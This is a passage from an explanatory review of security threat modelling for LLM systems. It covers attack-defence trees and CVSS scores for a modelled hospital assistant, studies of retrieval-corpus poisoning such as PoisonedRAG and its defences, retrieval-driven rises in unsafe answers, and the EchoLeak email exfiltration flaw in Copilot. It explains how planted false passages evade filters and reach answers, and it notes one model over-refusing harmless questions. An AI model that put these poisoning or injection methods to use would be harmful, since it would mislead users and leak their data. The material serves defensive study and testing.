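The analyst in the OpenClaw study considers the controls when rating each route but leaves them out of the tree. An attack-defence tree includes each control as a node attached to the attack step it hinders, and the analyst can recalculate the whole tree after adding one. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) break down the attacks on a hospital assistant and score the resulting risks. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), they add defences to the trees and compare what the defences achieve and cost. The hospital system exists only as a model on paper.

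### The system and the attacker's three goals

Patients and clinicians type questions into a web application, and a healthcare platform stores the electronic health records. An orchestrator connects both to the language model. It plans the steps needed to answer a question, calls tools and keeps the intermediate results. The tools include outside services such as translators and clinical knowledge bases. If a clinician asks about a patient's medication, the orchestrator might fetch the record, look up the drug in a knowledge base, build a prompt from both and return the model's answer.

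In earlier work, Nagaraja and Bahsi went through each component with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat such as spoofing and tampering. They drew eight trust boundaries and treated any data crossing one as a possible way in, but assumed data moving within a boundary was safe. The threats they found include ordinary computer attacks (such as stealing a password), attacks on the model itself (such as corrupting its training data) and attacks through what the model reads (such as prompt injection). A single attack can combine all three kinds.

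The trees have three roots: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and disrupting access to the system. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* gives detailed scores only for the first.

### Five ways to interfere with medical procedures

The root is an OR node with five branches:

- **Prompt injection:** the attacker gets control of what reaches the model and inserts instructions.
- **Session mismanagement:** the attacker takes over another user's session, or the system carries one patient's details into another's conversation.
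- **Orchestration errors:** the attacker adds, skips or misdirects steps in the orchestrator's plan.
- **Model tampering:** the attacker poisons the model, replaces it or extracts its contents.
- **Interception of the web session:** the attacker changes messages on their way between the user and the web application.

Poisoning the model is an AND node with three preconditions. The attacker needs access to the training data or pipeline, the hospital must have retraining or fine-tuning scheduled, and its filtering of the training data must be inadequate. A hospital that never retrains or fine-tunes its model has closed this route, although its supplier could still have trained on poisoned data.

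*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* lists the same three preconditions joined by "or", then says the attack becomes possible when "these conditions" hold, which leaves unclear whether the attack needs all three or only one. Shostack's outline for voting equipment has the same ambiguity. If each precondition independently has a 0.3 chance of holding, the attack is possible with probability 0.027 if it needs all three and 0.657 if one is enough.

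### Four risks, scored by the easiest path

Nagaraja and Bahsi derive four risks from this tree and rate the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5. Likelihood depends on the clinical or procedural knowledge the attack requires and its technical difficulty. As in the OpenClaw study, risk is likelihood multiplied by impact, and where several paths lead to the same harm, the most plausible one sets the likelihood.

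| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures carried out | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's details mixed into another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Misdiagnosis scores highest because the easiest path to it, direct prompt injection, requires no medical training or special access. Anyone who can type into the assistant can tell it to disregard its earlier reasoning. Manipulating the orchestrator or tampering with the model requires inside access or detailed knowledge of the system, so those paths are less likely and don't affect the score. The impact is 5 because missing a stroke or sepsis can delay lifesaving treatment.

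The likelihood of 4 is debatable. On Nagaraja and Bahsi's scale, 5 is for attacks that are trivial or have been seen in the field, and they chose prompt injection partly because it is easy and visible in real deployments. With a 5, misdiagnosis would score 25 and corrupted medication 20. The order of the four risks would stay the same, so the choice between 4 and 5 matters only if the hospital has a fixed threshold for action.

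The most likely way to cause an unauthorised procedure is to combine prompt injection with a manipulated orchestrator, because an injected instruction alone usually can't get a procedure carried out. But the tree puts prompt injection and orchestration errors on separate branches under an OR node, so it has no node for an attack that needs both. The analyst has to add one or handle the combination outside the tree, as Nagaraja and Bahsi do when they settle on a likelihood of 3.

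They also note that the score would change if the hospital hardened the prompt interface, since other paths would then become the easiest. In their likelihood table, intercepting the web session rates 3, and session mismanagement rates 3 for an outsider and 4 for an insider who knows how the sessions work. The misdiagnosis risk would therefore drop only from 20 to 15, or stay at 20 if the hospital counts insiders.

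### Preconditions, execution and defence nodes

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* divides each attack path into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and execution, the attack that the foothold makes possible. A sequential AND joins them because the preconditions must come first. For prompt injection, the attacker gains control of the prompt channel and then delivers the malicious prompt. Either part can contain alternatives.

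Nagaraja and Bahsi rate impact only at the root of the tree and rate only difficulty at the inner nodes. *Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree* (Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method for machine-learning systems that evaluates the risk at each node. Rating the harm at every step would count the same consequences several times. Rating only difficulty also lets Nagaraja and Bahsi reuse parts of the tree. Hijacking a session is equally hard whether the attacker wants to alter a diagnosis or steal records, so they can use that part of the tree under both goals.

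Each defence node stands for a family of controls and makes a step harder without removing it from the tree. A precondition for prompt injection might have multi-factor authentication attached, and the execution step might have a prompt filter. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) describes a general form in which a defence can have its own subtree, including attacks on the defence. Turning off OpenClaw's sandbox would be one such attack, since the sandbox blocks uploads from the shell.

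### Calculating one path

To put numbers on the steps, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit organisation, owns and manages it. Part of the score measures how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

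The standard has a fixed number for each possible answer. The ones that matter here are:

- Attack vector: 0.85 if the attacker can work over a network.
- Attack complexity: 0.77 if low, 0.44 if high.
- Privileges required: 0.85 if none, 0.62 if low, 0.27 if high.
- User interaction: 0.85 if none, 0.62 if somebody else has to do something, such as open a file.

The hospital system has no recorded flaws to score, since nobody has built it. For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore look for a published vulnerability in other software that resembles it and borrow its ratings. They list five ways to gain control of the prompt channel, all of them over a network:

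| Precondition | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's account | low | low | none | 2.84 |
| Take over a user's machine | low | none | none | 3.89 |
| Be a malicious user | low | low | none | 2.84 |
| Steal a session's API key | low | low | required | 2.07 |
| Intercept the web session | high | none | none | 2.22 |

For example, taking over a machine scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The attacker needs only one of the five preconditions, so their combined score is the highest of the five, 3.89.

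The execution step is direct or indirect injection. Both work over a network and require no privileges or user interaction. Nagaraja and Bahsi give the step the same complexity rating as most of the preconditions. Four of the five are rated low, so the execution step is too, and both kinds of injection score 3.89.

A sequential AND takes the lower of its two values, which are both 3.89 here. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, where 0.56 stands for a high impact on integrity, and the impacts on confidentiality and availability count as zero. Adding the two gives 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5, a High score.

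The majority rule for complexity is a weak point, because an attacker uses the easiest precondition whatever the others are like. Suppose the analyst discovers three more ways into the prompt channel, all of high complexity. Four preconditions now have low complexity and four have high, and in a tie the rule chooses high. The execution step falls to 2.22 and the final score to 5.9, although the attacker has only gained options. In an ordinary OR node, finding another alternative can never make a system look safer. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie-break conservative, but for a defender the conservative choice would be low complexity. The flaw doesn't change any of the final scores in the next table, because other values decide them.

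### What the defences buy

Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four sets of defences against prompt injection. They rate the cost of each defence from 1 (a small configuration change by one engineer) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

| Defences | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Final score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Tie sessions to known devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
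| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Filter prompts and separate instructions from data | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Tying sessions to known devices has the same limited effect as the higher salary in the safe example. It lowers the score for taking over a machine from 3.89 to 1.62, but the attacker can still hijack an account or be a malicious user, and both score 2.84. Hardening all five preconditions means also adding multi-factor authentication, short-lived session tokens, tighter permissions for users and API keys, and stronger encryption of web traffic. Together, these defences lower the highest score to 1.62.

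The cost column gives the range of costs among the controls in a set, not their total. Hardening all five is therefore listed at "2–3" and hardening one at "3", even though the larger set includes the device control and five others. Nagaraja and Bahsi set out to find which controls reduce exploitability most per unit of cost. That can't be worked out from these levels, because nobody knows whether a level 4 control costs twice as much as a level 2 one or twenty times as much. A hospital would have to estimate the staff time and money for each set before choosing.

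The benefit of human approval depends on which controls the hospital already has. It is the most expensive control, at level 4, but adding it after hardening the preconditions doesn't change the score, because the path takes the lower of two values and the preconditions are already at 1.62. If the hospital instead added human approval to the prompt filters and left the preconditions alone, the path would be min(3.89, 1.62) = 1.62, and the final score would drop by 0.6 points, from 5.9 to 5.3.

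Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as useful because it shows a team when two defences provide the same reduction. They still recommend human approval as a last resort for high-impact clinical actions. That recommendation is the stronger point, because a minimum, like the one in the OpenClaw scoring, ignores how much harder it is to get past two obstacles than one. A hospital that dropped human approval because the score didn't change could lose real protection.

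The best place to add defences also varies by branch. For orchestration errors, controls on the execution step alone (such as a list of permitted tasks and checks on their order) lower the score to 5.3 at a cost of 2–4, and hardening the preconditions achieves the same score at a cost of 3–4. For prompt injection, execution controls without human approval lower the score only to 5.9.

Nagaraja and Bahsi leave logging, alerts and regular key changes out of the score because these controls don't make a first successful attack any harder. They can still shorten an attack and limit the damage, but a hospital has to justify them separately.

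### Can CVSS tell these attacks apart?

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) found that established scoring systems barely distinguish between attacks on language models. The researchers collected 56 attacks of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and model extraction. Three language models rated every attack under four scoring systems, one of them CVSS. The researchers then averaged and rounded the ratings and reviewed the reasoning behind them. The results varied least for factors with a fixed set of answers, like those in CVSS. Averaging and rounding can hide differences, so the study may overstate the problem.

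Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the objection applies to attacks scored in isolation. They argue that CVSS can distinguish between whole paths even when it can't distinguish between single attacks, because a path passes through several components, each with its own weaknesses.

Their results support this only in part. They score 15 branches across the three goals, and 13 of them score 7.5. One reason is that the formula caps exploitability at 3.89, and a path reaches that cap whenever its preconditions and its execution step each include one alternative that is as easy as possible. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge the clustering and attribute it to their choice of network-reachable attacks and a single type of high impact for each goal. They add that the branches still differ in where the weakness is, and that the scores spread out once defences are in place.

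This makes the scores more useful for comparing defences on one path than for deciding which path to deal with first. Prompt injection, session mismanagement, orchestration errors and model tampering all score 7.5, so a hospital has to read the trees to choose between them.

The two papers also rank some branches differently, although the same researchers scored the same modelled system in both. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment*, intercepting the web session has a likelihood of 3 and model tampering 2 or 3, because tampering requires access to the model's weights or training pipeline. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, tampering has an exploitability of 3.89 and interception only 2.22. The later paper bases its tampering score on borrowed vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit over a network, whereas the earlier one assumes that an attacker would have to breach the hospital's infrastructure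 or already work there.

### How the score hides the knowledge base

Indirect injection includes poisoning a clinical knowledge base, so that the assistant reads the attacker's instructions when it looks something up. It scores 3.89, the same as direct injection. The execution step takes the higher of the two scores, so removing the knowledge base from the tree would still leave the score at 7.5. A team that tests only what determines the score could therefore type malicious prompts into the web application and never test a poisoned document in the knowledge base.

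Suppose the hospital then adds filters that cover only what users type. Direct injection falls to 2.22, but indirect injection and the path both stay at 3.89. The final score is still 7.5, but the knowledge base now determines it. The table of defences shows 5.9 for prompt filters because Nagaraja and Bahsi apply them to the whole execution step, which assumes that they work as well on retrieved documents as on typed prompts. A tester should check that assumption before anyone relies on the 5.9.

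The knowledge base is even easier to overlook in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment*. The paper gives it no likelihood score of its own and includes it only in the score of 4 for prompt injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi expect model poisoning and session hijacking to be the paths that matter after the hospital hardens the prompt interface.

Another problem is that the tree places both kinds of injection after the same five preconditions, all of which concern the channel between the user and the assistant. But an attacker who can edit an outside knowledge base doesn't need to hijack a clinician's account or intercept web traffic. When Nagaraja and Bahsi illustrate their method with indirect injection, they give a different precondition, that the system uses outside resources without sanitising them.

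If the analyst gave the knowledge-base route this precondition instead, hardening the other five would not protect it. Multi-factor authentication and device checks keep impostors out of the web application, but they don't stop a poisoned article that arrives through a service the hospital trusts. The 5.3 for the hardened system would then apply only to attacks through the user's channel. If outside articles were as easy to tamper with as the rest of the path, the branch as a whole would still be at 7.5. Experiments on corpus poisoning give some idea of how easy such tampering is, though not for this hospital.

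A simple remedy is to score every leaf separately and plan at least one test for each kind of entry point, even if another leaf scores just as high.

### Ratings that clinicians could check

Nagaraja and Bahsi assigned all the ratings themselves, and changing a single one can change the result. They assume that an attacker can take over a clinician's machine without the clinician doing anything. If the clinician first had to open a malicious file, that precondition would score 2.84 instead of 3.89. No other precondition scores higher, so the whole path would start at 6.5 instead of 7.5, the same reduction the hospital gets from tying sessions to known devices.

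Neither paper tests the attacks or the defences on a working system. Nagaraja and Bahsi plan to ask healthcare professionals and security practitioners to validate the earlier scores. Clinicians might well dispute some of the impact ratings. For example, mixing up two patients' details is rated Moderate because staff can often catch and reverse the error, but giving a patient a drug based on someone else's allergy history could be fatal.

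Clinicians can check a tree only if they can read it. Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues tested 25 people in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024) and found that they understood attack-defence trees well, but all of them had technical backgrounds. Schiele and Gadyatskaya later compared 53 computer science students with 49 students, mainly from law, governance and policy. The computer scientists had an average of three years' programming experience, while the others had two and a half months. Both groups had the same 90-minute lecture, then took an optional quiz and drew three trees as homework.

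The two groups did about equally well at drawing trees. When they turned a written description into a tree, 62 per cent of the less technical students and 65 per cent of the computer scientists matched the original on all seven counts that Schiele and Gadyatskaya used, such as the number of AND nodes. The trees they made up themselves were of similar quality. Both groups strongly agreed that the trees were useful for communicating about attacks, and most wanted to see them again.

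The students found reading the trees harder. Both groups answered about 90 per cent of questions about root nodes correctly. On leaf nodes, the less technical students got 40 per cent right and the computer scientists 70 per cent, a statistically significant difference. On attack vectors, the routes an attacker can take, the scores were 34 and 45 per cent. Schiele and Gadyatskaya conclude that a limited technical background is enough for people to accept and use the method. Their quiz results give less reason to think that people who accept a tree understand it, whatever their background. This matters for the hospital because the ratings are on the leaves.

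The participants were also students who had volunteered their coursework, and the quiz used only trees without technical labels. An earlier study by Lallie and colleagues found that computer scientists did considerably better than others with fault trees. Schiele and Gadyatskaya suggest that technical labels in that study, such as "sshd_bof(1,2)", partly explain the difference. The hospital trees contain steps such as "session fixation" and "KV-cache leakage". The analyst would need to rewrite these in plain language and explain what each would do to a patient before asking a clinician to review the trees.

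## Poisoning a retrieval corpus: two conditions that must both hold

In the hospital trees, a poisoned knowledge base is part of the indirect injection leaf, whose score comes from vulnerabilities in other software. Researchers have since measured this attack directly by planting texts in large document collections and counting how often the answers change. Their experiments show that the leaf is better drawn as an AND node, because the retriever has to select the planted text and the text then has to lead the model to the attacker's answer.

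### From document to answer

During ingestion, before anyone asks a question, a RAG system splits each document into passages, or chunks. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each passage into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers). Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors.

When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results:

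similarity = q₁ × p₁ + q₂ × p₂ + … + qₙ × pₙ

With vectors of only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to a passage at (0.9, 0.4) and 0.62 to a passage at (0.1, 0.9). The system ranks the passages by similarity and keeps the top k, often five. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each passage and reorders them. The system then builds a prompt from the question and the k passages, usually with an instruction to answer from those passages, and the language model writes the answer.

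The ranking measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it is true. The model receives only k passages, so an attacker needs to fill only some of the five places, even in a corpus of millions of documents.

### The PoisonedRAG experiment

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues took questions with short factual answers, chose a wrong answer for each and tried to make a RAG system give it. For example, they tried to make the system name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. The attacker can add a few texts to the corpus but can't read the rest of it or query the language model.

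Each planted text has two parts. The first makes the text resemble the question, so the retriever ranks it highly. The second is a passage of about 30 words that states the wrong answer as fact. The researchers had GPT-4 write these passages and kept a draft once a model with only that draft as a source gave the wrong answer. This took fewer than three drafts on average, so an attacker who can add documents needs little skill or money.

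The experiment has two settings, which differ in what the attacker knows about the retriever. In the black-box setting, the attacker can't see or query the retriever and begins the text with the question. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's weights and adjusts the wording to bring the text's vector closer to the question's. The attacker can't see inside the language model in either setting.

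Zou and colleagues used three public sets of questions, each with its own corpus: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). They attacked 100 questions from each set, planted five texts per question, and set k, the number of texts retrieved, to five. In the black-box setting, with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the attack succeeded on 97, 99 and 91 per cent of the questions, respectively. Without an attack, the system answered 70, 80 and 83 per cent correctly. Across eight language models, the black-box success rates ranged from 88 to 99 per cent.

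A larger corpus gave little protection. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the black-box attack still succeeded on 94 to 100 per cent of questions, because a planted text only has to outrank passages relevant to the same question. When the researchers asked 1,000 other questions, black-box texts were retrieved for 0.3 per cent of them and changed none of the answers, so a team that checks accuracy on a random sample of questions would probably miss the attack.

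### Removing one condition at a time

Zou and colleagues also planted each part of the text by itself to test the two conditions separately. The table shows the black-box results. The first figure in each cell is the share of planted texts that reached the top five, and the second is the attack's success rate.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |
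| Question part only | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| False-answer part only | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |

The second row fits an AND node with one child blocked. The retriever selects every planted text, but the texts contain no false answer and the attack almost always fails. In another comparison, the researchers planted strings optimised to make a model give the wrong answer. The retriever selected none of them, and the attack succeeded only 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

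In the third row, the false answer alone does surprisingly well. On HotpotQA, the false passages already resembled the questions closely enough for the retriever to select nearly all of them, so the attacker met the first condition without extra work. An analyst who rates retrieval as difficult because it sounds technical would be wrong for this corpus.

The study also tested ordinary prompt injection, with planted texts that instruct the model to give the wrong answer. This succeeded on 62 per cent of Natural Questions, 93 per cent of HotpotQA and 71 per cent of MS-MARCO questions. The false passages succeeded more often. They contain no instructions, so a filter that searches documents for hidden instructions would miss them. The attack tree therefore needs a separate leaf for false facts, beside the one for prompt injection.

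### Multiplying the two chances

The AND node gives a simple formula:

chance of success = chance of retrieval × chance of the attacker's answer, given retrieval

If the retriever selects either all five planted texts or none for each question, the attack's success rate should be the share of planted texts selected multiplied by the rate at which the model gives the attacker's answer when all five are present. On MS-MARCO these were 0.89 and 0.99, which gives 0.88, and the measured success rate was 0.91. On Natural Questions they were 0.96 and 1.00, which gives 0.96, and the measured rate was 0.97.

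The estimates are slightly low because the retriever sometimes selects only some of the planted texts, and that can be enough. Zou and colleagues measured success by the number of planted texts among the five passages, again in the black-box setting:

| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
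| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

A fuller estimate multiplies the chance of retrieving each number of planted texts by the attack's success rate with that number, then adds the results. If each planted MS-MARCO text independently had a 0.89 chance of being retrieved, about 56 per cent of questions would get all five, 35 per cent four and 9 per cent three. The predicted success rate would then be 0.95. The measured rate of 0.91 lies between this and the all-or-none estimate, which suggests that the retriever's misses cluster on certain questions. With only 100 questions, the difference could also be due to chance.

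The table also shows why false passages alone could succeed on 69 per cent of Natural Questions when the retriever selected only 48 per cent of those passages. The chance that the retriever selects at least one false passage for a question can be higher than the share of false passages it selects.

The formula is correct even though the two chances are not independent, because its second factor is the chance of the attacker's answer *given* retrieval. Testers will get that factor wrong if they measure it under conditions that differ from actual retrieval. A model shown one planted text by itself gives the attacker's answer almost every time, because the researchers selected texts that have this effect. When four genuine passages accompany the planted text, the model gives the attacker's answer about half the time.

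The same text also has to meet both conditions, and improving it for one can make it worse for the other. With LLaMA-2-13B as the language model, the white-box method raised the share of texts selected on MS-MARCO from 89 to 94 per cent, but the attack's success rate fell from 91 to 74 per cent. Zou and colleagues suspect that adjusting the wording sometimes alters the text's meaning. The choice of question also matters, because if the corpus answers it well, the genuine passages probably both compete for places in the top five and contradict any planted text that gets in.

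Both factors assume that the text is already in the corpus, so a full tree needs a third child for getting it through ingestion. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. If a hospital accepted only reviewed articles, and an attacker had a 5 per cent chance of getting a set of false ones past the reviewers, the MS-MARCO figure of 0.91 would fall to about 0.05. In the OpenClaw case, by contrast, the agent opens any support email, so only the last condition is left.

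### What the first defences achieved

Zou and colleagues tried four defences. One was to reword the user's question before the search so that it resembles the planted texts less. On MS-MARCO, this cut the share of planted texts selected from 89 to 70 per cent, but the attack's success rate fell only from 91 to 79 per cent, because the attack can still work without a text or two. On the other two datasets, the success rate stayed at 87 and 93 per cent.

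Two filters did little or nothing. One looks for text with unusual wording, but GPT-4 had written the false passages in fluent English. The other removes exact duplicates, but the five passages for each question were all different.

Retrieving more passages had the largest effect. When k was 50 and there were still five planted texts, at least 45 of the retrieved passages were genuine, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41 per cent. The planted texts can still be retrieved under this defence, but they are less likely to produce the attacker's answer. However, every answer takes more computation, and the attacker can respond by planting more texts.

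More elaborate designs helped somewhat. Two systems that judge the quality or relevance of retrieved passages reduced the success rate of black-box attacks to between 73 and 87 per cent. An agent that searches in several steps reduced it to between 52 and 72 per cent, perhaps because it writes its own search queries, which match the planted texts less closely.

### One planted text, longer documents and newer models

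The early success rates depend heavily on the choice of five planted texts and five places. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one text per question, which is easier to plant and harder to notice. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reran PoisonedRAG under both conditions with Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024. With five planted texts, 96 of 100 HotpotQA responses contained the attacker's answer, which reproduced the original result. With one planted text, the count fell to 60 on HotpotQA and was 64 on Natural Questions.

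Even these lower counts overstate the attack's success, because they include answers that mention the false claim only to reject it. When a second language model judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, the figures fell to 35 and 42 per cent. Zou and colleagues had also counted any answer containing the attacker's words. Their check by hand found smaller differences, such as 92 per cent instead of 97 for GPT-4 on Natural Questions, but planted texts usually filled all five places in those tests. A model given both true and false passages may be more likely to discuss the conflict.

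The other texts in a corpus can also make a planted text harder to retrieve. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard datasets and ten expanded versions. The attacks worked well on the standard datasets but lost much of their effect on the expanded ones. This is consistent with the 21-million-passage result if the added texts are relevant to the same questions, since unrelated passages would not push a planted text out of the top five.

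In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question its best chunk kept after splitting. At a chunk size of 128, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept 32 per cent. In their tests, a chunk needed to keep about 70 per cent to survive reranking reliably, and no PoisonedRAG document reached that level. They then designed an attack whose documents stay convincing wherever the system splits them. Its typical document kept 81 per cent, and only 7 per cent of its documents fell below the threshold.

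Chunking therefore stops a careless attacker more reliably than an informed one. Even a careless attacker may succeed with a short document, because the system has no need to split it. *Confundo* (2026) notes that existing attacks work when documents are too short to trigger chunking, and the original PoisonedRAG texts were only a few dozen words long. A tester should plant both short and long documents if the scope of the test allows planting.

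Some attacks need more than one document. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) studies a pair that does harm only when the system retrieves both, which adds another child to the AND node. Vector search alone retrieved both documents in 38 per cent of cases. Combining it with another search method reduced this to zero in every configuration tested.

The same study included newer models, and attack success ranged from 47 per cent for GPT-5.3 to 93 per cent for Llama 4. These figures aren't comparable with PoisonedRAG's because the attack has a different goal. They do show that the second factor varies greatly between models, so a team that changes its model has to measure it again.

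### Defences that compare the passages

Some newer defences are designed for cases where an attacker controls only a few of the retrieved passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, which divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately and then combines the answers. If five passages are split into five groups, one planted text can affect only one of the five answers. For some questions, RobustRAG's designers can then prove that a limited number of planted texts can't corrupt the combined answer, a guarantee called a certificate.

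A certificate covers attacks only up to the number of planted texts it assumes. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a more recent defence of this kind, retrieves eight passages in its default test and lets the attacker control 20 per cent of them, rounded down to one. An attacker who gets five texts into the top eight controls a majority of the retrieved passages.

Dahal and Xiong compared KeywordAgg, which they adapted from RobustRAG, with TrustRAG, which groups similar passages to find planted ones and then resolves conflicts among the rest. The table shows the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim. Each row includes only the questions on which the judge reached a clear verdict for both defences (77 to 79 per row).

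| Test | KeywordAgg | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one planted text | 38% | 11% |
| HotpotQA, five planted texts | 71% | 10% |
| Natural Questions, one planted text | 23% | 9% |
| Natural Questions, five planted texts | 57% | 3% |

KeywordAgg does much worse when planted texts can fill all the places, as expected from the reasoning about majorities. Even with one planted text, it barely helps on HotpotQA, perhaps because those questions require facts from several passages and the defence processes each passage separately. TrustRAG does about as well against five texts as against one. Five texts arguing for the same false answer resemble each other, which probably makes them easier to group.

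The scoring method can change the result of such a comparison. Scored by word matching, TrustRAG had no net effect on HotpotQA with one planted text, because it prevented 20 bad answers and introduced 20 new ones. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 and confirmed 16 of the prevented answers but only 6 of the introduced ones. In the other 14 answers counted as introduced, the system had mentioned the false claim while questioning it.

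Detectors that look for suspicious patterns in the retrieval scores were the least reliable. One caught 59 of 60 bad answers when there was one planted text but none when there were five, so a tester who planted only one would have found the defence nearly perfect. This is probably because a single planted text stands out from four genuine ones, whereas five planted texts leave no genuine ones to compare them with.

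The defence that was easiest to add made the attack more successful. When Dahal and Xiong instructed the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, its endorsement of the false claim rose from 35 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 per cent on Natural Questions. In an attack-defence tree, this instruction would have to raise the attacker's chance of success, whereas an analyst would normally assume that such a control makes the attack harder or has no effect.

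### Safe models with safe documents

Retrieval can change a model's behaviour even if nobody has tampered with the corpus. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven language models, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. The share of unsafe answers, as judged by another model, rose markedly with retrieval for eight of the eleven. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent.

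Harmful passages explain only part of the increase. About 95 per cent of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer to the question, and the rates for all eight models were still higher when the researchers counted only those sets. The table shows five of the eleven models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
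| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found that models sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. One model, for example, used a passage about police GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. Models also added their own knowledge, although they were instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources. Gemma's low rate is misleading because the model also refused 22 per cent of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages.

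Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, qualify the finding about safe documents. They chose the documents themselves and tested five small open models with 346 harmful questions. Every model gave the most harmful answers when a document contained the requested information. When the documents covered the same topic but didn't contain the answer, harm rose clearly in Qwen-2.5-7B, rose slightly in another model, and stayed near or below the no-document level in the other three. Irrelevant documents made all five models safer, so longer input alone can't explain the effect. The two studies used different models, documents and judges, and either result might change with a newer model.

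They agree that testing the model alone isn't enough. Qwen was the third safest of the five models when tested without documents, but the least safe when the documents contained the answer or covered the topic. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2025) similarly found that existing safety measures for language models didn't capture how vulnerable the models were to planted documents that make a system refuse to answer.

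A model-only test can also make a system look weaker than it is. An and colleagues optimised attack prompts against Llama-3-8B without retrieval, and most of them failed once the system added documents. Prompts optimised with a fixed set of documents did better but still lost some effect in use, because the extra text in the prompt changed the search and the retriever selected different documents from those the attacker had prepared for.

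## EchoLeak: how one email could draw data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams, Word and other office programs. It is a RAG system that retrieves from the emails, files and chats its user can open. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could get private data out of Copilot by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

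The tree for EchoLeak needs more nodes than one for the PoisonedRAG experiments, where the attack was complete once the model gave a wrong answer. The text planted in EchoLeak also had to get data out of the system.

### Dates, severity and evidence of use

Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in the same month. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public documents, dates the first repair work to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June.

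GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record, lists two severity scores for the flaw. Microsoft scored it 9.3 (Critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (High). Both used CVSS, the scoring system from the hospital trees, and both gave the flaw the highest possible exploitability score, 3.9, because the attacker works over a network and needs no account or help from the victim.

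The scores differ because Microsoft counted the damage as spreading beyond the flawed component and added a low impact on integrity, whereas the database did neither. When damage spreads, CVSS uses a different impact formula and multiplies the total by 1.08. Microsoft's score is therefore 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.3, and the database's is 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5.

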